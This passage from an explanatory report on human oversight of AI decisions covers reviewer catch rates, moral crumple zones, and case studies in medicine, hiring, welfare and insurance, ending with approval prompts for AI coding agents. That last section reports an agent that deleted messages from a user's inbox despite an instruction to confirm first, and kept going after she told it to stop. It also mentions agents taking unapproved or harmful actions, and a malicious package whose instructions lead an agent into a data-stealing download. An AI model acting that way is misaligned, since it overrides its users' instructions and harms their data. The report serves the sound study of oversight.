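false alarms: f = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows what happens to one reviewer, with a sensitivity d′ of 1.5, as she raises her criterion. The last column assumes that 5% of the system's outputs are wrong.

| Criterion c | Catch rate d | Correct outputs overturned f | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
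| 0 | 77% | 23% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 4% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Moving the criterion from 0 to 1 cuts her catch rate from about 77% to 40%, although her ability to judge a file has not changed. It also removes most of the errors she was adding. She improves on the unreviewed system only in the last row, where she misses nearly nine in ten of its errors.

Rare errors push a reviewer towards the bottom of the table. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best criterion depends on her sensitivity, on how common the signal is, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In this version of the model, it is

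c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − e)/e) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

If both mistakes are equally bad and 5% of outputs are wrong, the best criterion for this reviewer is about 2. If 1% are wrong, it rises to about 3, and her catch rate falls to roughly 1%. An official who approves almost everything may therefore be minimising total errors, given what she can see. It is also rational to lean somewhat towards a good system. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that an ideal reviewer uses two criteria, and needs less evidence to agree with the system than to disagree.

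The relative harm of the two errors can push the criterion the other way. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the best criterion drops to about 0.4, at which the same reviewer catches 63% of errors and overturns 12% of correct refusals. But she has to know that her employer weighs the errors this way. Her own incentives may be the reverse, since nobody notices a wrong refusal that she approves, while an override may mean writing a report, as it might for the Dutch caseworkers who use Avola. Sterz and colleagues also describe "learned carelessness," in which people stop checking a system that has been reliable for long enough, and nothing bad happens for a while.

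A reviewer with less time gathers less evidence, so her sensitivity falls. If d′ drops from 1.5 to 1, the criterion that minimises her total errors rises from about 2 to 2.9, at which she would catch fewer than 1% of the system's errors. Time pressure also makes overturning a decision more burdensome, because approving a file takes a second and rejecting it takes an explanation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with expertise in the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

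The model also shows that a seeded test should measure how often officials overturn correct files, as well as how many planted errors they catch. Consider two officials who each catch 40% of the planted errors. One overturns 4% of correct files and the other 20%. From these rates, the formulas give the first a sensitivity of 1.5 and a criterion of 1, and the second a sensitivity of 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.5. The first might catch more if the office made overriding easier. The second needs better information or training, and would do more damage if encouraged to override. A test that counts only catches would score them the same, and would give full marks to someone who rejects every file. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring how often people wrongly change the true ones.

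Real files don't fit neatly into two bell curves. An official may have a sensitivity of 2 for arithmetic slips and close to zero for errors from a faulty record that she and the system both use, so a single average would mislead. Unfairness is even harder to assess because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker note, someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score a reviewer against it. A single refusal may also look reasonable when the unfairness lies in a pattern across thousands of refusals.

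### How oversight rules can protect bad systems

Green thinks these problems undermine the whole policy. Of the 41 policies he studied, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. His first objection is that most research finds people unable to do what the policies expect. His second is that if reviewers don't stop the errors, a rule that permits an algorithm as long as someone reviews it gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

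Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

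Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame onto the people who operate a system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation. By the chief's account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even an investigator who stopped 90% of the wrong matches and never rejected a right one would, out of every 100 matches, let through about ten wrong ones alongside four right ones. Green concludes that the people who chose the system are more responsible than the people who operated it.

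Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the press blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they were trying to judge, and the gauge they used instead misled them.

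Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how a rule can help create the problem. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots responded wrongly. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The handover therefore counted as correct operation, even though research had shown that people perform badly in sudden handovers, and the pilot was the only component left that could fail. A law that treats a human reviewer as the last safeguard could put an official with 15 seconds per file in the same position.

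Sterz and colleagues use a definition under which a person is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone in a moral crumple zone gets the blame without all three. People in that position may sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those with a meaningful choice.

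Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to software after months of inquiry. Elish also limits her subject to how the public and the media assign blame, and leaves legal liability aside. She doesn't oppose automation, and credits it with making flying much safer overall.

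### The case for better-designed oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence against human oversight but think it is too early to give up on oversight. People have caught automated errors in some settings, and researchers are learning what helps. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat failures of oversight as a design problem, caused by the technology and the organisation as well as the person. They would spread the work over several layers, so one person corrects individual outputs while others look for faults across many cases and retrain or redesign the system.

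Several of the proposed changes would affect sensitivity or the criterion in the signal detection model. Officials who form their own view before seeing the recommendation are less likely to anchor on it, which should raise their sensitivity. Training that exposes them to real system errors should also raise it. The EDPS wants organisations to protect staff from reprisals when they override a system, which would reduce the personal consequences of a false alarm and so lower the criterion.

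Selecting which files people read could help more, because it changes how rare the errors are. In the example of 10,000 refusals with 500 errors, suppose a screening step picks out 1,000 doubtful files that contain 300 of the errors. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, using the best criterion for those files, would catch about 172 errors and add about 66. The final error rate would be 3.9%, compared with 4.8% if she read all 10,000 files using the best criterion for the full set, and she would have ten times as long for each file. But the other 200 errors would reach applicants without review, so the benefit depends on how good the screening is.

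Green allows that design can help. He calls the limits of improved oversight an open empirical question, and mentions asking people for a preliminary decision first as a promising technique. He is sceptical because organisations usually adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. His opponents partly agree. Sterz and colleagues also warn against writing oversight into law without a clear idea of what makes it effective, and the EDPS says that oversight should not compensate for a defective system.

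Green argues that even reliable reviewers would give agency leaders and vendors someone else to blame, and better design does not solve this problem. The AI Act partly addresses it by making the deployer, not the official, responsible for appointing people with competence, authority and support. After a run of wrong refusals, a regulator could ask the benefits office who set the caseload. The office could reply with training certificates and a screenshot of the reject button. Without a measure of the share of errors that reviewers catch, the regulator would find it hard to show that this evidence was not enough.

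## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Organizations seldom know what share of AI errors their reviewers catch, because someone would first have to establish which outputs were wrong. Researchers can measure this share in experiments, where they either plant wrong advice or use cases with known answers.

### Doctors checking AI diagnoses

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers set a recommendation for each recording by hand, but presented it as coming from an AI system. The physicians had read beforehand that this system was 96% accurate in validation. Nine of the first ten recommendations were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the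 last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken.

With the AI's recommendations, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

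Half the participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This did not help, although Green and others have thought the technique promising. In the last block, this group's final answers were 52% correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who answered before seeing the AI's were not significantly worse at the end of the experiment than at the start. These participants could still judge the sounds, but too often dropped a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The gap between the groups does not prove that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, it is about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

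Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was good, participants missed the first standard, scoring 81% while the AI alone scored 90%. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than the unaided answers, so they missed the second. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's falling reliability unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because its advertised accuracy of 96% made them doubt themselves.

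The study has limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. No participant could examine a patient. A real system would rarely drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The last block also changed two things, so its results don't show how much the mismatched traces contributed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A clinic is unlikely to keep using a tool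 that is wrong 30% of the time, so these figures measure how people respond to wrong suggestions from a tool they trust, not how often patients would get a wrong result.

A study of knee scans had a much better outcome. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament in 200 MRI scans, once with an AI system and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI system was real, and nobody had altered its answers. The clinicians' average accuracy was 87.2% without it and 96.4% with it.

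The clinicians made 290 mistakes with the AI's help, out of 8,000 readings (40 clinicians times 200 scans). In 132 of the 290, the AI was wrong and the clinician had got the same scan right without it. That sounds like a failure of review, but the study's breakdown of outcomes also allows a catch rate to be worked out:

| | Share of all readings |
|---|---|
| AI wrong | 9.1% |
| AI wrong, clinician right with AI | 6.1% |
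| AI wrong, clinician right without AI | 7.0% |
| AI right, clinician wrong with AI | 0.6% |

The clinicians therefore caught about 67% of the AI's errors. They would have avoided 77% of them working alone, so the wrong advice led them into some errors. But they hardly ever rejected correct advice, and their final error rate was 3.6%, far below both the AI's 9.1% and their own unaided rate of 12.8%. In this study, human review clearly constrained the system.

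The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to be sure why one went so much better. The knee clinicians had each patient's history and physical examination as well as the scan, while the AI had only the scan. They had also seen examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses beforehand, and each diagnosis came with a confidence level. Even with these measures, the AI misled specialists an average of 1.6 times each and clinicians from outside the specialty 4.5 times, though the non-specialists also gained most from it. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. Clinicians made more mistakes where the AI's stated confidence was low, despite a warning not to rely on it there.

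The researchers suggested hiding the AI's answer on scans where it was likelier to mislead than to help. In a simulation, hiding it on 16 of the 200 scans cut the number of misled readings from 132 to 77, but also undid 27 of the AI's 833 corrections. They picked the 16 scans using the same data they tested the idea on, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new patients. The study also differed from ordinary practice, in which a doctor has to consider more than one injury.

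All three experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because wrong answers were fairly common in them. The signal-detection model predicts that people will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to catch than a misclassified heart sound. Each heart sound is either normal or abnormal, but choosing one man over one woman can be reasonable, and the unfairness may appear only across many choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment on whether overseers correct discrimination, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service.

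First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did a five-minute addition task and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted a person's performance. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs drawn from these participants, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

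The generic version of the AI gave grades that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who worked without AI tended to choose women and Germans. Those who used the generic version discriminated against women and Italians. Among those who used the fair version, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Deference to the AI does not explain this result. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair version no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either version's recommendations. Participants were not aiming their overrides at the discrimination, although a personnel department with these results would have recorded an override rate of around 45%, which looks like vigorous oversight. Participants'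 own preferences about applicants influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without one, and the grades shifted the remaining choices towards men.

EU Policy Lab (2025), which published a summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim is well supported. Whether oversight made matters worse depends on the comparison. Women fared worse under the generic AI with human overseers than under the professionals alone. But they would almost certainly have fared worse still if a firm had let the same AI choose automatically, because the overseers passed on only part of its bias. In that sense, the overseers constrained the system a little, mostly by disregarding its output.

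The task was also artificial. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and never met anyone, and "performance at work" meant adding up numbers.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is often the only number that an office has, because software records it automatically. With e again as the system's error rate, d as the catch rate and f as the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn,

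override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Three offices that each process 1,000 files could all report an override rate of 1%:

| | Wrong outputs | Errors stopped | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Office C | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

Reviewers in Office A make no mistakes, those in Office B miss nine errors in ten, and those in Office C introduce more errors than they correct. A low override rate therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, because careful reviewers also rarely override a system that is nearly always right. In the knee study, clinicians departed from the AI's answer in only about 7% of readings but caught two-thirds of its errors.

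However, reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. Estimating that error rate, and so telling Office A from Office B, requires an audit of a random sample of outputs. If the audit finds that 10% of outputs are wrong and the office overrides 1%, its reviewers are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

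A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors either. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, mostly to detain them. Green also reports that judges often decide more harshly against Black defendants than against white defendants with the same risk score. These judges' overrides tend to make outcomes worse.

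### Polish job centres and an American insurer

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. A member of staff interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer. According to GISWatch, the system gave each entry a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's category. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that roughly a third of unemployed people were put in the group classed as lacking "employment potential", which shut them out of most employment programmes, and that they had no right of appeal.

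The government presented the algorithm as a tool to advise staff, but staff changed the profile it assigned in fewer than one case in 100, according to official figures from the period. Given the ceiling above, if the algorithm put one person in ten in the wrong group, staff corrected less than a tenth of those mistakes, but if it misplaced only one in 200, they could have corrected all of them. No published error rate establishes how many mistakes staff corrected, and "wrong" is hard to define for a judgement about someone's prospects.

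Given what is known about the offices, careful agreement is unlikely to explain all of that figure. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the rules made a profile difficult to change. Staff also faced the pressure from managers described earlier. The offices were short of staff and had little to offer. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people got a place on a programme, so a clerk's effort to move someone into a better profile might have gained that person nothing.

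The override rate may also miss some of what staff did. Staff entered the interview answers, so a clerk who disagreed with the likely result could have recorded an answer differently to get another profile, and this would not have counted as an override. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. She studied the Polish system using several methods and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped what staff could do. If so, training staff about automation bias would have changed little. The government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds related to data protection.

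Time records can reveal more than overrides. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to compare the test or treatment on certain claims with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. The software passed mismatches to a company doctor for refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

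Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims, or 100 hours in total. Some reviews may have been longer, but if properly reviewing a patient's file takes five minutes, the doctors could have reviewed at most 1,200 files, or 0.4% of the claims, even if they spent no time on the others. This limit holds whatever their override rate was.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payment for routine tests. The figures do not show how many of the refusals were wrong. If the only question was whether a diagnosis code appeared on a list, the software may well have answered it correctly nearly every time. But in that case the doctor's signature added nothing, and a law meant to have a doctor review refusals did not protect a patient with an unusual medical reason for the test.

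### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best real-world evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores.

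De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident as a natural experiment. They compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. This held even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. Green thinks most research suggests the opposite, but acknowledges that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

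The finding deserves weight because the staff were doing their ordinary work, with real families and no researcher in the room. But it covers only scores that the software had miscalculated. Staff might be much worse at noticing a score that was calculated as designed but misjudged the family. Screeners also followed some of the miscalculated scores.

People may also resist wrong scores partly because they pay little attention to many scores, accurate or not. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Mid-range scores would then have little effect, right or wrong, and the danger would be in extreme scores that are wrong.

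### Information, time, authority and feedback

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the successful reviewers knew something the system did not. Allegheny's screeners had heard the allegation, while the tool worked from administrative records about the people involved. The knee clinicians had the results of a physical examination. Participants in the heart-sound study had the same recording as the AI, plus the patient's sex and age group and the stethoscope's position on the chest.

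An explanation from the AI can't replace this kind of information, because it comes from the system under review. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, advice from a deliberately biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also displayed explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

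Even reviewers who have outside information sometimes miss errors. Green describes London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. An officer can compare a match with the person in the street, but many evidently trusted the computer anyway.

There is less evidence on time, since none of these studies varied how much time reviewers had. The Cigna case shows that review is impossible below some minimum time. Above that minimum, the right amount depends on the task. The knee clinicians took an average of nine seconds per scan with the AI, down from 14 without it, and were more accurate. A regulator who set a minimum time per file would catch the worst cases but could not assume that slower reviewers were better.

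Almost everywhere, including in the Polish job centres, reviewers had formal authority to override the system, but the difficulty and risk of using it varied. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval and still departed from wrong scores, so a moderate obstacle need not stop a reviewer who has good reasons, though a personal risk might. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research indicating that doctors who disagree with an AI system could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong, and a hospital that counts on her as a safeguard would be relying on her to act against her own interest. Similarly, professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two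 conflicted.

Holding reviewers responsible can also make a safeguard more effective, if they are responsible for getting the answer right. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in personnel selection, cites flight-simulator research which found that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. In another simulator study, participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not. That result conflicts with the research that Green cites, in which the bias persisted despite such instructions, and with the knee study, where a warning was not enough. Instructions probably help most when the reviewer has an independent way to check the system, as a pilot does with a second instrument.

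Feedback may be the condition that organisations neglect most. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Participants in the heart-sound trials were not told which of their answers were right, and most did not notice that the AI had stopped working. Reviewers can also lack feedback in ordinary work. A clerk in Poland who accepted a wrong profile would not learn of the error through an appeal, because there was no appeal process, and a Cigna doctor would not hear from a patient who paid the bill without appealing.

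Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can watch for shifts across thousands of cases. A hospital could compare the AI's diagnoses with later test results each month and tell its doctors which kinds of cases the system was getting wrong. Unlike a general warning to be careful, this would give a doctor a reason to distrust a particular recommendation. The comparison would also give the hospital the error rate it needs to interpret its doctors' overrides.

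## Approval prompts for AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may face dozens of decisions in a single task, whereas a doctor checking an AI diagnosis makes one per scan. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the code, edit several files, install a package, run tests and upload the result, and an approval prompt can interrupt any of these steps. The agent writes a command, for example one that deletes a folder, and sends it to the program that runs its tools. That program pauses and shows the user the command. It runs the command if she approves, and if she refuses, the agent has to try something else or ask her what she wants.

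Much of the published data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default, under which the agent could read and search files freely but needed the user's approval to run a command or change a file.

In Baum and Laux's terms, this user is a gate, because nothing happens until she clicks. The prompt therefore gives her time to stop a dangerous action, but recognising the danger is harder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the command may not contain the information she needs. Uploading code is routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public, and the command can look the same in both cases. The programmer Simon Willison gives a more malicious example in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A software package comes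 with instructions to fetch some "model files" before running its tests. The user sees an ordinary download command, but the program it fetches steals her data.

### Official guidance on checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or permanently deleting files. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by opening a database outside its job, and wherever users set their own limits. Under the framework, approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and the system should refuse an action if nobody is available to approve it.

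Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance the same month. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to require approval before high-impact actions, such as system resets, outbound network connections and deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it.

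The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants human oversight of higher-risk activity, with named people responsible. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an agent's instructions should state when it must stop and seek approval, but organisations should not rely on instructions alone. They can also route the agent's traffic through a program that holds any connection outside agreed limits until a person approves it.

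Telling an agent to wait for approval does not force it to wait. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. No separate program was holding its commands until she approved them.

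Neither the Singapore framework nor the joint guidance specifies a catch rate. The Singapore framework comes closer, because it calls on organisations to audit their human overseers and treats a low override rate or very quick responses as possible signs of rubber-stamping. The joint guidance recommends testing whether an agent can get around human approval. Such testing would find a flaw in the software, but not a user who approves everything.

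### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change, starting with the finding that users approved 97% of permission prompts.

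Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands. As with override rates, no one can tell from the figure whether that inference is right without knowing how many of the commands were dangerous.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, so they do push back on some kinds of request. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another solution, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans users stop. Rejection rates also vary between tools. *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a list of proposed changes, file by file, before the agent writes any code. They approved 82% of its plans.

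Developers' own accounts support Anthropic's reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

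Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many prompts they approve. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise unusable. People may also be more willing to admit skimming prompts than skimming code, which their colleagues see.

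### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

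The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers had refused. The sampling error for the testers' rate is about two percentage points either way.

Testers also did worse the more prompts they had already seen. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but differences between testers may also contribute. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked through prompts fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random.

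The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that the test environment was safe to break, which would make them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so its figures don't show whether they missed the danger or saw it and approved the command anyway.

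Approval prompts worked much better in Yan's experiment. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and wrongly refused only about 6% of the necessary ones.

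Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. The two studies also counted different things. Nearly nine in ten of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that hardly anyone would call dangerous, but only about one in five let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The 13.6% figure therefore describes technical commands shown one after another to people who are trying to get something else done, as many developers see them, rather than approval prompts in general.

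### Standing permissions

Users who tire of prompts can usually switch some off. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option, and users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover a tool that formats code. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" looks similar but permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or contact other computers.

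As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that amount to the same thing. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean about 48% of users have one of these broad permissions, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about 24%. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

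Users cannot catch a dangerous command at an approval prompt if the prompt never appears. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, as testers did, and a quarter of dangerous commands arose in sessions that started with prompts off, users would stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall. This estimate does not include the effect of allow-rules. An organisation with these results could still truthfully report that its agent prompts for human approval by default.

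The problem seems to grow with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports, from earlier Anthropic research, that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Wu and colleagues note that the same research found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. That can be good supervision if they are watching when a dangerous command runs, but a command that deletes a database may take less than a second.

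Official guidance covers standing permissions in less detail than prompts. The joint guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if software checks permissions only once, at start-up. IMDA presents CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, as a case study in meaningful oversight. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command, which is more powerful, is permanent for that project or command. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands and asking the user again when it detects one, even if the command matches a pattern the user has already allowed.

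In Yan's study, however, permanent "yes" answers did little of the damage. One group set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had personally approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. It isn't clear why people who had written rules then approved more. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so differences between participants may explain some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt would have stopped whatever a standing permission let through.

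### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as a 7. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

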